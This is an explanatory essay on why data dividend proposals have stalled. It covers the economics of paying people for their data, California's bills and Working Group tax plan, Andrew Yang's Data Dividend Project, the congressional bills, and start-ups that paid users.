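# Why data dividend proposals have stalled, and what that predicts for sharing AI wealth

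## What is a data dividend, and where did the idea come from?

A data dividend is a payment to the public for the use of data that people generate. Companies such as Google and Facebook record what their users search for, write, buy and look at. They earn money from this data, mainly by targeting ads at those users and more recently by training AI models on it. The dividend would return part of that income, either to people directly or to a public fund acting on their behalf. The term reached a wide audience in February 2019, when California governor Gavin Newsom proposed a data dividend in his State of the State speech.

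In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) found no agreed definition of "data dividend". They drew up six questions that any scheme has to answer: where the money comes from, who runs the scheme, which technologies it covers, whether it rewards past data or only future data, how it pays out, and how it values each contribution.

A related term, the AI dividend, means a payment to the public out of the profits or shares of AI companies, whether or not data is the reason for it. *The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposed a fee on big technology companies' generative AI products that incorporate data from people who never explicitly signed over the rights, with the money going to Americans. This is also a data dividend, because the data is the reason for paying. A government that took shares in an AI company merely because the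 company had grown rich would be creating an AI dividend but not a data dividend.

### Three ways to pay

The most literal kind of data dividend pays each person for their own data. The amount might be bargained, as a wage is, or set by a formula that estimates how much each person's records improved a model. Researchers call the formula version "meritocratic". Vincent and colleagues simulated it on ten well-known datasets by estimating how much worse a model would perform without each record and converting that estimate into money. The payments depended heavily on the conversion rule, a technical choice that few voters would notice. One simple rule gave nearly everyone the same sum when each person had supplied one record. Two other rules that seem just as reasonable produced payments about twice as unequal as American incomes, and under one of them the median man in a census dataset received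 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

A second approach taxes data-rich companies and spends the money on public goods. The main example is the *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) by the California Data Dividends Working Group, volunteer scholars and practitioners who took up Newsom's idea. They recommended a data dependence tax, which would charge companies in proportion to how much they rely on user data, roughly measured by their number of users. The revenue would go to things like education, public wifi and savings accounts for newborns. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax on the profits of generative AI raises money but may not change companies' data practices, whereas an exemption for companies that compensate creators gives them a reason to change.

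Nobody receives a cheque under such a tax, and critics have doubted that it should be called a data dividend. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay* that an idea about paying users "quickly morphed" into one more tax for governments short of cash. That account is hostile, but the working group did make this shift deliberately.

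The remaining approach is a fund that pays everyone the same amount, modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which shares the state's oil wealth among its residents. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed one in 2018. Quartz (2018) reported that he wanted a 5 per cent tax on the gross revenues of Facebook, Google, banks, credit card companies and similar businesses. He expected the tax to raise about $100 billion a year, or roughly $400 for every American adult.

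The California Data Dividends Working Group also considered equal payments, but rejected them. It assumed a modest tax that would raise about $1.31 billion a year, a tenth of California's corporate tax revenue, or roughly $33 per resident. It also worried that revenue would fall in a recession and that legislators would then cut school funding to protect a popular cheque. Hughes's estimate is more than ten times higher, mainly because it taxed the whole revenue of a much wider set of companies, including banks. The size of an equal payment depends on the tax that funds it, and neither plan based its tax on a measurement of what the data was worth.

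### A hundred people and one model

A small invented example makes the economics easier to follow. A company collects film ratings from a hundred people, trains a model on them to recommend films, and earns $1,000 a year from the model. The early ratings teach the model most of what it needs. With ten people's ratings it would earn $700, with fifty about $955, and with all hundred the full $1,000. (The formula 1,050 × *n* / (*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of people, gives these figures.)

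The *average value* of one person's data is the income divided by the number of people, which is $10. The *marginal value* is what the company would lose if only that person, say Ana, withdrew her ratings. With the other ninety-nine people's ratings, the model would earn $999.52, so Ana's are worth 48 cents to the company. Both figures are correct, but a campaigner who divides revenue by users gets $10, while a company deciding how much to offer Ana gets 48 cents. If the company paid all hundred people the marginal value of their data, it would spend $48 and keep $952.

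Leaving together helps, though less than one might expect. If fifty people withdrew, the company would lose $45, and if ninety withdrew, it would lose $300. The business would be in danger only if nearly everyone withdrew. The California Data Dividends Working Group compared the situation to a shirt assembly line, where nobody will buy a single seam, only the finished shirt.

Data is also *nonrival*, which means that many people can use it at once without using it up. The American Economic Association, summarising research on the subject, wrote that "Data is not an oil field." A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but if a second company trained its own model on the same hundred people's ratings, the first would still have all of them.

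Now suppose Ana never shared her ratings. The other ninety-nine people include her sister and a dozen people with similar tastes, so the model can guess her ratings fairly well from theirs. This is a *data externality*, in which one person's data reveals things about others and so makes their data less valuable to buy. Ana's refusal protects little of her privacy, so she has little reason to hold out for a good price, and the company has little reason to offer one. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) analysed such a market in *Too Much Data* and concluded that it pushes prices too low and leads people to share too much. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if the market closed.

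The last concept, *resource rent*, comes from mining and oil. It is the income from a natural resource beyond what it costs to extract, counting a normal profit for the investor as a cost. If a barrel sells for $70 and costs $30 to find and pump, the rent is $40, and the owner of the ground can claim most of it without giving the driller a reason to stop. The rent from the film company's ratings is harder to calculate. Say the company spends $800 of its $1,000 on engineers, computers and the free service that attracts people to rate films. The remaining $200 could equally come from the ratings, good engineering or a lack of competitors, and the company's accounts do not separate the three.

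### Labour, property or common resource

The oldest argument still made for a data dividend is that producing data is work. Schemes to pay for internet content with tiny payments go back to the late 1990s, but the modern argument starts with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*. Lanier objected to people giving up their data in exchange for free services, because this sends the financial returns to a few companies and gives users no reason to supply anything better. In 2018 he and four economists and engineers published *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues), which contrasts two attitudes. Under "data as capital", companies collect data as a natural by-product of people's consumption and keep the proceeds. Under "data as labor", data belongs first to the users, and payment encourages them to produce more and better data.

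They attribute the zero wage to monopsony, a market in which a few dominant buyers can hold the price down. Their evidence comes from related markets. An experiment that randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found that the supply of work responded only weakly to pay, which lets a buyer underpay. Their own study of a Microsoft programme that rewards people for searching with Bing found an even weaker response. These results support the claim about bargaining power but are in tension with the claim about incentives. If a higher reward barely increases searching, then paying people adds little data, though it might still improve the quality.

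They favoured a mix of competition, regulation and a union of data workers as the remedy. Posner, a law professor, and Weyl, an economist, described the union in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). Members would reach Facebook through the union's own platform, so the union could shut off access during a strike. Facebook would then lose both the members' data and the advertising income from their visits.

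The obvious difficulty is that a competitive labour market pays workers roughly their marginal value, or what the last worker adds, which is 48 cents in the film example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rejects the proposal in *Radical Markets* on this ground. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accepted that the value of extra data for any one fixed task eventually drops steeply, but argued that large datasets make harder and more valuable tasks possible, so overall returns might fall slowly or even rise.

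They may be right, and that would strengthen the case for paying users as a group, but it does not determine how much to pay Ana. Suppose the film model worked only with all hundred people's ratings. Each person's marginal value would then be the full $1,000, and the company could not pay that to everybody. Whether returns fall or rise, marginal value does not provide a way to divide the income, so it has to be divided through bargaining or politics. Lanier has since applied the argument to large AI models. In a lecture recorded by UCTV, *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), he described such a model as a collaboration among the people whose text and images went into it, and proposed calculating which of them most influenced a given result. This approach suits a specialist whose rare material shapes an answer better than it suits someone with a hundred ordinary ratings.

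Others start from property rights. If people owned their data, they could sell it. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, make the most careful case, which rests on efficiency more than on fairness. Because data is nonrival, society gains when many firms use the same records. A firm that owns its customers' data may hoard it for fear of helping a rival. Consumers have no such fear, so if they held the rights they would sell widely, keeping back what they considered too private, and the outcome would be close to optimal. *Consumers should own their data*, a column by Jones and Tonetti for general readers, gives the example of Tesla drivers selling their driving data to several carmakers. The drivers would pay more for their cars, since Tesla would no longer get exclusive use of the data as part of the price, but fees from other buyers could offset the increase.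 The main gain would be safer cars and faster progress, and drivers might end up with little extra cash.

The data externality is the weak point of the property argument. A consumer who sells her data weighs the price against her own privacy, but not against her sister's, which the sale may also affect. Ownership is also unclear. The political economist Divya Siddarth argued in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that rights over data have to be collective, because an email has a sender, a receiver and perhaps several people in copy, and a photograph may carry five people's names. The law review article *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds and calls for democratic institutions in place of individual rights. Jones and Tonetti's result may well hold for a car's braking records, but it looks much less secure for messages, photographs and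 friendships, which are a large part of what social media companies hold.

The third justification treats data as a common resource. Hughes took the idea from Alaska, whose oil he described to Worth (2018) as "a common wealth" that the state's people had agreed they all owned. He did not think data was literally the new oil. In the essay that set out his plan, quoted at length in a reply by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he wrote that one person's data is worth little and that everyone had helped to create "a new commonwealth of information about ourselves". Hughes's argument therefore starts from the low marginal value of one person's data. If the value lies in the collection, the claim to it belongs to the whole public, and equal shares are a natural way to divide it.

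This avoids a question that troubles any scheme of individual payments. Ioana Marinescu, an economist who has studied Alaska's fund, asked it in the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice's *California Wants to Copy Alaska and Pay People a Data Dividend*: "Is my data more valuable than your data?" Alaskans do not face that question with oil. The common-resource view also has a possible legal form, since American states already hold some assets, such as navigable waters, in trust for the public. Huq (2022), in *The Public Trust in Data*, argues for extending that form to personal data.

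The Niskanen Center raised three objections in its reply. Legislators would struggle to define data (do keystrokes count, or satellite images of traffic?). Data can move to another country far more easily than land or oil, so a tax on it would be easier to avoid. And if data is nonrival and benefits everyone, governments should subsidise its creation, not tax it. The last objection is strong against a tax on collecting data, which could reduce how much is collected. It is weaker against a tax on rent (profit above the normal level), because a company that recovers its costs and earns a normal profit still has reason to continue. This tax would, however, require someone to measure the rent.

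Vincent (2026), who led the 2019 simulations, has suggested reversing the burden of proof. Tax authorities would presume that a fixed share of the rent from a highly capable AI system comes from the "data commons" of public websites, open code, posts and clicks. He uses 50 per cent as a placeholder. A company with $10 billion in such rents would owe tax on $5 billion, or on $2.5 billion if it could show that half of the data behind its model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise governed sources. The scheme is a sketch, and it would need auditors who can trace a model's abilities back to its data, which is hard. The common-resource argument began with social media companies and is now applied to AI. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI companies, which hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars while payments to the people whose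 work trained the models are in the low billions.

### What counts as failure

A legislative proposal made since 2019 counts here as a failure if no legislator introduced a bill, if the bill did not become law, or if the law produced neither payments nor spending. A private scheme from the same period failed if it did not pay its members. Payments that people did receive still count as a failure if they were too small or too brief to matter to them. A plan that never promised payments should not be counted as a failure for not making them.

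Whether a data dividend is too small is a matter of judgement, but existing payments offer a comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that a one per cent levy on India's digital economy, shared equally among 1.43 billion residents, would give each person about 203 rupees a year, or 17 rupees a month. PM-KISAN, the Indian government's cash support for farmers, pays each recipient household 500 rupees a month.

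## What became of California's data dividend?

Governor Gavin Newsom announced the idea on 12 February 2019, five weeks into his first term. He told the legislature that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data" and that he had asked his team to develop a proposal. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits* that he did not say what form the dividend would take. He also praised the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that lets people find out what data companies hold about them and have it deleted. The dividend would have added a claim on the money companies made from that data. James Steyer, founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had helped to write the privacy act, expected to introduce a dividend bill within weeks. No such bill seems to have reached the legislature.

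By May Newsom had a team working with data scientists and legislators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants companies collecting personal data to share the wealth with Californians*. Jaron Lanier was also meeting lawmakers to discuss possible models. The options at that point were:

- a fund like Alaska's
- a payment or reward that goes straight to consumers who let a company sell their information
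- a state tax on the businesses, with the revenue redistributed to consumers

The newspaper reported that officials had little idea what the data was worth. Companies' finance teams put values on the data of different types of customer, but no state or federal agency oversees those estimates. The lack of a reliable value is a serious obstacle to paying individuals, because somebody has to set each payment, but it is a much weaker reason for not proposing a tax. A legislature can take 2 per cent of a company's revenue without working out how much of it came from data, just as it taxes profits without working out which employee earned them. It would have to choose a rate and decide which companies pay even if it knew what the data was worth.

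The newspaper also described the dividend as a payment due when businesses sell personal data. That definition would have excluded much of the money made from such data, because Google and Facebook mainly sell advertisers access to their users and keep the data themselves. A charge on data sales would fall mostly on data brokers, which compile and resell consumer profiles.

Bob Hertzberg, the Senate majority leader and a co-author of the privacy act, was an early supporter, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *California’s Governor Signals Potential Threat to Businesses’ Use of Consumer Data*. Later in 2019, he said in Techwire's *Legislator* that he expected the work to take "a few years" because lawmakers would first have to deal with problems left over from the privacy act. He disliked schemes that resemble airline miles, which he thought risked "giving richer people more money", and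 preferred a royalty that companies would pay to the government to hold in trust for residents. He thought Newsom was "just trying to start a conversation". Newsom's spokesman told Techwire that he had no update on the proposal. There is no public sign that the governor's office ever released a proposal.

### Stern's two bills

Henry Stern, a Democratic senator from the Los Angeles area, took the idea furthest in the legislature. He saw the dividend as more than a tax and asked whether technology companies were "taking a proper equity stake" in the society they had disrupted. The Los Angeles Times reported that he had proposed a joint legislative committee to study a data dividend. The bill that fits this description is Senate Bill 752, although its text does not use the term "data dividend."

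Stern introduced the bill ten days after Newsom's speech, and on 8 April 2019 he rewrote it as *The California Master Plan on Tech Equity* (California Legislature, 2019). The new version would create an advisory Commission on Tech Equity to study how technology affected work, privacy, the media and inequality, and to recommend policies on taxation and the "fair distribution" of the benefits. A joint committee of nine senators and nine Assembly members would then turn the commission's advice into a plan by January 2024.

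The joint committee was in the bill for two weeks. Stern removed it in the 22 April version and kept only the commission, whose recommendations the state would not have had to follow. Two Senate committees then approved the bill, by 16–0 and 5–0. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that the proposed joint committee had cleared a Senate committee, but by then the bill no longer contained it.

According to the California Legislature's record, the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file on 13 May. The file is a list of bills that would cost the state money, which the committee decides on together at a single hearing. Three days later the committee held the bill instead of sending it to the full Senate. The bill lapsed in February 2020.

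At the same hearing, the committee voted 6–0 for a second Stern bill, Senate Bill 730, *Commission on Tech Equity* (California Legislature, 2019). This bill would have created much the same commission, so the committee may have seen no need for both. The full Senate passed SB 730 by 38–0 on 28 May, with ten Republicans in favour. Two Assembly committees approved it by 7–0 and 8–0. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then put it on its own suspense file and held it on 30 August.

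The final text of SB 730 came closer to Newsom's idea than SB 752 had. One of the commission's nine seats would go to a company that sells consumer data and another to a company that builds products from it. The members were to propose by January 2021 ways for such companies to "take an equity stake in the future of California". That phrase is hard to interpret, because in most plans for sharing technology wealth the public takes a stake in the companies, not the other way around.

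Google and its sister company Waymo listed SB 730 in their lobbying reports for each of the first three quarters of 2019, and the trade group TechNet listed both of Stern's bills. But these reports give only bill numbers, in long lists, and do not record which side a company took, so they are weak evidence that lobbying killed the bill. Dislike of handing out money also cannot explain much about why California failed to set up even an advisory body to work out what a data dividend might be, since neither bill would have paid anyone.

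### The Working Group's tax

The California Data Dividends Working Group wrote the detailed plan that Newsom's staff had not produced. Its volunteers circulated a draft in August 2020, and the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, published the plan as *A Data Dividend that Works*. The group claimed that California could carry out the plan immediately, without new technology.

The main measure was the data dependence tax. A company's tax bracket would depend on the number of Californians whose data it stores, with higher rates for companies that hold data on more people. The state would apply the rate to the company's Californian revenue, calculated from the share of its sales made in the state or the share of its users who live there. California already divides up companies' income in a similar way for its corporate tax, and under this method a company gains little by moving its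 headquarters.

The group chose to tax revenue because many data-heavy companies then had high revenue but little profit while they expanded. A threshold would exempt small users of data, such as, in the group's example, a car dealership that uses customer records to schedule appointments. The Berggruen Institute promised in its press release that only the most data-dependent companies would pay.

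Counting users avoided the problem that had troubled officials in 2019, which was how to value a person's data. Companies already knew roughly how many users they had, and the privacy act already defined who counted as a Californian consumer. The group considered two more precise charges but recommended neither. A charge per unit of data would have relied on companies assessing themselves, and a charge for each use of data required a counting technology that did not yet exist.

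However, the number of users is a crude measure of how much a company depends on data. Suppose a supermarket chain with a loyalty card and a social network each hold data on ten million Californians and each have $1 billion a year in revenue from the state. They would fall into the same bracket, and at a rate of 1 per cent each would owe $10 million. If the supermarket makes two cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the tax takes half of its $20 million profit. If the social network makes 30 cents on the dollar, the tax takes a thirtieth of its $300 million profit. Yet the supermarket would sell nearly as much food without its loyalty data, while the social network could hardly sell targeted advertising without its data. The threshold would not exempt the supermarket, because it excludes only companies with few users. One of the group's principles was that companies that do not rely on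 private data should pay less, so the group would have needed some further test.

The group offered a simpler alternative, a flat tax on every company that meets a yes-or-no test of data dependence. It suggested starting from the privacy act's tests, which covered any business that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, had personal information on at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or got at least half its revenue from selling personal information. A large plumbing firm would have qualified on revenue alone, and the group accepted that legislators would need to adjust the tests. It preferred the brackets, though it admitted that drawing them was "more an art than a science" and that powerful interest groups would have time to shift them in their favour.

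Data brokers would pay a separate flat tax on sales of personal data, with no exemption for small sellers. The group did not propose a rate for either tax, leaving both to research the state would commission.

The group had other objections to individual cheques besides the small size of an equal payment. It argued that if people sold their data one by one, the poorest would be under the most pressure to sell their privacy. Payments based on each person's estimated contribution would create new inequalities, as simulations by Vincent and colleagues had shown. (Vincent was also an author of the plan.) The group also argued that if the value comes from combining many people's records, the money should buy things that many people use. This last argument is good against paying people different amounts, but weaker against equal cheques, which also treat the data as common property. Against equal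 cheques, the group relied mostly on its worry about school budgets.

A new Data Relations Board, modelled on existing state boards, would study the data economy and advise the government. The group also wanted the board to explore longer-term projects. One was a set of public data trusts, with tax credits for companies that contributed non-personal data. Another was a similar credit for companies that dealt with data cooperatives.

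The Berggruen Institute said that it would press the legislature to act. No legislator appears to have introduced the plan as a bill.

### Paying for journalism instead

The next serious attempt to charge companies for data came in 2024 and was meant to rescue local news. Senator Steve Glazer's Senate Bill 1327 proposed a 7.25 per cent "data extraction mitigation fee" on the money the largest platforms earn by giving people free services in exchange for their data and attention, which the platforms then sell to advertisers. The bill called that exchange barter. The fee applied only above $2.5 billion a year in such receipts, so in practice only Amazon, Google and Meta would have paid it. Glazer expected it to raise about $500 million a year, mostly for tax credits to news organisations that employ journalists.

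This was a better design than the Working Group's in one respect. The fee was based on advertising income rather than the number of users, so the supermarket in the example above would have owed nothing on its groceries. The proposal also specified a rate and a beneficiary. The Senate passed it 27–7 in June 2024, with exactly the 27 votes needed for the two-thirds majority that California requires for a new tax. The Assembly never voted on it.

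Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who had been a co-author of Stern's SB 730, was pursuing Assembly Bill 886, which would have made large platforms pay news publishers out of advertising revenue for using their journalism. The bill was related to the data dividend, but the platforms would have paid for articles rather than their users' data. The Assembly passed it 55–6 in June 2023, but Google opposed it, and Wicks dropped it in August 2024 in exchange for an agreement with the company.

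Under that agreement, the state was to put $70 million of public money into a fund for newsrooms over five years, and Google was to add $55 million. The fund would have received an average of $25 million a year, a twentieth of what Glazer expected from his fee. Google would also continue about $10 million a year of existing grants to news organisations. In 2025 Newsom cut the state's first payment from $30 million to $10 million because of a budget shortfall.

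A further bill, Assembly Bill 796, would have taxed digital advertising. It stopped in committee in January 2026.

The only payment that came out of these years was for newsrooms, under an agreement in which Google agreed to contribute in place of a law. Consumers, to whom Newsom had promised a dividend, were not a party to the agreement.

### From data to shares in AI

Newsom returned to the subject of sharing technology wealth in 2026, this time because of AI. On 21 May he signed an executive order on AI and jobs. His office's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (Governor of California, 2026), listed "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore. Universal basic capital gives everyone income-producing assets, such as shares, whereas a basic income gives them cash.

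The phrase does not appear in the signed *Executive Order N-6-26* (State of California, 2026). The nearest provision required the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 15 October 2026, ways of encouraging AI that serves the public good. These could include "voluntary or mandatory programs" that direct part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses of AI that the market would not otherwise fund. That would be a levy on AI companies, but the money would go back into AI projects, not to residents. Newsom also told officials to support employee-owned companies and to review severance pay, including payment in shares. Those measures might help workers at particular firms, but they would not give Californians in general a share in anything.

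He went further in a Substack essay on 26 June, calling for a national public equity fund to give every American a stake in the AI economy. The fund would take a major ownership position in that economy and use the revenues to support workers whom automation displaces, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026). *Newsom Floats Federal Wealth Tax After California Deal Fails* (Clanton and Carson, 2026) also found few details of how the fund would work. The essay proposed a federal tax on billionaires too, although Newsom was opposing a similar tax in California at the time.

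Newsom had moved from a data dividend to an AI dividend. In 2019 he said that Californians deserved a payment because their data "belongs to you". In 2026 he argued that automation could produce enormous gains and that everyone should share them. The newer argument is more practical because a fund that owns shares receives the same return whether or not anyone can work out what the data contributed. But only the federal government could set up a national fund, whereas Newsom could have sent a data dividend bill to his own legislature at any time after 2019. Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he is considering a run for president, and he leaves the governor's office in January 2027.

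Newsom's last big AI initiative as governor is about safety. In November 2026 he released recommendations for independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and emergency shutdown powers. In a statement that Newsom's office published in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put strong standards, independent verification and shutdown powers into law, but did not mention sharing the companies' wealth.

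## What became of Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project?

Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project tried to win payments under California's existing privacy act, whereas Newsom's dividend needed a new law. Yang, an entrepreneur, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of universal basic income and also proposed making data a property right. The nonprofit he founded after the campaign listed a data dividend among its programmes from the start, according to The Week's *Andrew Yang is launching a nonprofit*. He launched the Data Dividend Project on 22 June 2020 as a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

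The project aimed to sign up more than a million people, mainly Californians, by the end of the year, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang is Pushing Big Tech To Pay Users For Data* (2020), which reposts a report from The Verge. Yang's estimates of what members would receive varied widely. He told The Verge that they might find $20, $50 or $100 in their PayPal accounts. A few days later, according to Matyus's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project wants you to get paid*, he put the minimum at around $10 a month and the maximum at thousands, and said that Californians who signed up could have money within days or weeks.

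### The threat and the law behind it

Yang (2020), in *Make tech companies pay you for your data*, set out the plan, which would work roughly like this:

1. Californians sign up online and name the project as their "authorized agent", the privacy act's term for someone who makes requests on a consumer's behalf.
2. The project gathers hundreds of thousands of members. On their behalf it can ask what a company knows about them, have the data deleted and forbid its sale.
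3. It warns companies such as Facebook and Google that it will use those rights unless they pay.
4. Companies that want to keep the data agree a price, and the project passes the money to its members.

The privacy act lets people make requests through agents, and companies must answer those requests. It also bars companies from refusing service to people because they used their rights, so members could have made the threat without losing their accounts. But the act does not require companies to pay for data or negotiate with agents. It allows them to offer people money for their data, so a deal would have been legal, but a company that did not want one could carry out the requests instead.

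American labour law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union its workers have chosen, but no company had such a duty toward Yang's project when it tried to bargain in 2020. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Congress and the states create the same duty for companies that deal with data associations, with a neutral arbitrator to settle deadlocks.

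The threat was also weaker than it looked. The right to forbid sales threatened data brokers, but much less so Google and Facebook, which mostly keep the data they collect. (Since 2023 Californians have also been able to stop companies sharing their data for advertising across different websites, which would have made the threat stronger.) Members could have Facebook delete what it had collected from them, but Facebook could still collect more the next day. Unlike Europe's privacy law, the act did not require companies to minimise what they collect, according to a Washington Post article. To withhold data for good, members would have had to stop using Facebook, as in the strike that Posner and Weyl imagined.

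Even a strike of a million people would have cost Facebook little. *Data Dividends*, an essay on the economics of paying for data, estimates that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has average revenue of about $40 per user per year. A million average users would bring in $40 million, or about 0.06 per cent of the $70 billion Yang gave as Facebook's annual revenue. American users bring in more than average, but even if they brought in five times the average, the loss would be under 0.3 per cent.

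Vice's *Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Isn't Radical, It's Useless* calculated that paying a million members $100 each would cost a company $100 million, when Facebook had already absorbed a $5 billion fine for mishandling users' data. Lindsey Barrett, a privacy lawyer at Georgetown, told Vice that a payment too small to matter to a company will not change its behaviour. That is a good objection to Yang's hope of reforming the industry, but it does not show that the money would have been worthless to members. Receiving $100 a year from each of several companies would have been more than any other data dividend scheme had managed.

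Members could not sue a company that ignored their requests, because the act let individuals sue only over certain data breaches and only the state's Attorney General could enforce those request rights. This undercuts the account by Rownd, a company selling software for managing user data, which named the litigator Enoch Liang as the project's founder and said that the threat of class actions would make companies negotiate. The project offered to tell people which breach claims they could make, and that may have been its most realistic way of getting them money, but compensation for a breach is not a share of the income from data. Vice pointed out that the project's terms of service contained a forced arbitration clause, so members also gave up some of their power to sue.

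### What agents have achieved since

Other organisations have tested the agent provision. Consumer Reports (2021), a nonprofit best known for testing products, sent opt-out requests to 21 companies for 124 volunteers in California. Acxiom, a large data broker, told Consumer Reports that its online portal did not accept opt-outs submitted by agents, so staff posted paper requests to a PO box in Arkansas.

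Requests to see or delete data take more work. The California Attorney General (2021) proposed changes to the rules on what proof a business may demand from an agent. A business can ask for the consumer's signed permission and can also have the consumer directly confirm it or prove their identity. If twenty companies had each contacted a million members this way, the project would have had to persuade its members to answer up to twenty million messages to get their data deleted.

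These obstacles can be overcome. Permission Slip, an app that acts as its users' agent, has helped people submit more than two million privacy requests, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Its users gain privacy but no money. The app does not offer to hold back requests in exchange for payment, so its record does not prove that no company would pay. The record does show that companies can receive very large numbers of requests and keep operating, which suggests they would have had little reason to pay Yang's members to hold back theirs.

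Some supporters of collective bargaining over data would prefer that it not involve payment. *Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review, calls for democratic organisations that negotiate over how platforms may use data, and argues that paying people could lead them to hand over even more. Yang's plan carried that risk, because its members would have earned money by leaving their data with the platforms.

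### A project with no recorded ending

There seems to be no public record of how many people joined the Data Dividend Project, or of the project negotiating with a company, sending out a payment, or announcing its closure. Its latest trace of activity appears to be an online panel in November 2020, to which CoinDesk invited the project's leaders (*My Data, My Money*, 2020). Yang announced in January 2021 that he was running for mayor of New York (The Washington Times, 2021), and he lost the primary that June.

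Yang had not given up on the idea. In October 2022 he became an adviser to Pool Data, a company building cryptocurrency payment systems for "data unions", groups that pool their members' data and sell access to it. CoinDesk's *Andrew Yang, an Ex-US Presidential Candidate, Joins Web3 Platform Pool Data* (2022) quoted Pool Data's chief executive, Shiv Malik, as saying that Yang had until then taken "a legalistic rather than a tech approach".

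As far as outsiders can tell, the project failed. It recruited people with talk of money within weeks and left no evidence of paying them. Yang's move into another campaign may explain why it went quiet, but even a more attentive founder would have had no legal way to make companies negotiate.

### Two bills in Congress

The project also promised to lobby for new laws in other states. Oregon had already considered one in 2019, the Health Information Property Act, which would have compensated people when companies made money from their health data, according to *When would online platforms pay data dividends* (2022). It did not become law. In Congress, two bills from the same year would have provided a price for data and a legal claim to it, both of which Yang's plan needed.

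Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the DASHBOARD Act in June 2019. It would have applied to companies with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States that earned a material amount of money from user data. At least once every 90 days, these companies would have had to tell users what data they collected and what it was worth. They would also have had to report the total value of their users' data to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would have developed methods for calculating it.

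*When would online platforms pay data dividends* describes an imbalance in which only the companies know what the data is worth. Disclosure would have eased this, but its effect on bargaining would have depended on how the value was calculated. Facebook already published its average revenue per user every quarter, so people would have learned little from a disclosure based on that figure. A company could also have replied that the marginal value was far lower than the average. Disclosing the marginal value would probably have discouraged people from asking for anything. The bill also gave users no right to charge the disclosed amount.

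Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had introduced the Own Your Own Data Act in March 2019. The bill declared that people own the data they generate on the internet and required social media companies to obtain a licence from each user at registration. It did not set a price for the licence, so a company could have offered its service in exchange for a free one. Most people would presumably have clicked "I agree", the habit Yang complained about in his article. People can make money from owning their data only if they are able to refuse to license it, which is hard when their friends, family and customers are all on the same platform.

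Neither bill reached a vote. If both had passed, users would have owned their data and seen an estimate of its value, but they would still have needed a way to bargain collectively.

### Start-ups that did pay

Some companies bought data from people directly, without waiting for legislation. Root Vault, an early attempt, was a browser extension that recorded its users' browsing so that they could sell it. Its co-founder, Seth Goldstein, never attracted enough users to sustain the business, and the housing crisis wiped out its main customers, mortgage brokers. It closed, according to Money's *Forget Facebook, Meet The Company That Will Pay You*.

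Datacoup, a New York start-up, tried again in 2014. It paid people up to $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and card transactions, with more for linking more accounts. Time reported that it removed identifying details and planned to sell the data to advertisers. Nearly 1,500 people joined its trial, according to VCPost's *New York startup Datacoup wants your data for $8 a month* (2014). When it opened to the public, it had over 1,200 active testers and more than 10,000 people waiting, according to Sustainable Brands' *Datacoup Lets Users Unlock the Value of Their Personal Data*. If every active tester had earned the maximum, it would have paid about $9,600 a month. It seems to have closed since.

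*The quest to reclaim our data* (Foroudi, 2019) reports that CitizenMe, a London company that collects data through surveys and linked accounts, paid its users around £5 a month on average in 2019. These payments are real data dividends, but they are small and hard to increase.

*Data Dividends*, whose writer founded the data company Cybersyn and described closing it in *Lessons from Cybersyn*, explains that paying people in cash makes a company's costs grow in proportion to its users. A free app costs very little for each extra user, so its cost per user falls as it grows. At $8 a month, a million users would cost Datacoup $96 million a year. Meta, with a far larger advertising business, earns around $40 a year from its average user. Instead of cash, it gives them Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which people probably value at much more than $40.

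Recruiting users takes a further share of the revenue. Suppose an app sells a user's data for $10 a month and pays the user $8, keeping $2. If advertising costs $30 per new user, each one has to stay for fifteen months before the app recovers that money, not counting staff or computers. Buyers may also see little reason to pay every month. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of the data rights group PersonalData.IO, told Vice that one month of location data reveals where someone lives, how often they go out and whether they exercise, so "I don't need to buy it next month."

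People willing to sell their data cheaply are also often not the people advertisers most want to reach. *Data Dividends* notes that this willingness varies with income and demographics, and that the same people tend to join several schemes. Two apps with 100,000 users each, half of them in common, can offer a buyer only 150,000 different people. Paying more to attract wealthier users is expensive if everyone gets the same rate. If an app paying 1,000 users $8 a month raises the rate to $20 and gains another 1,000 users, its monthly payments rise from $8,000 to $40,000, or $32 for each new user.

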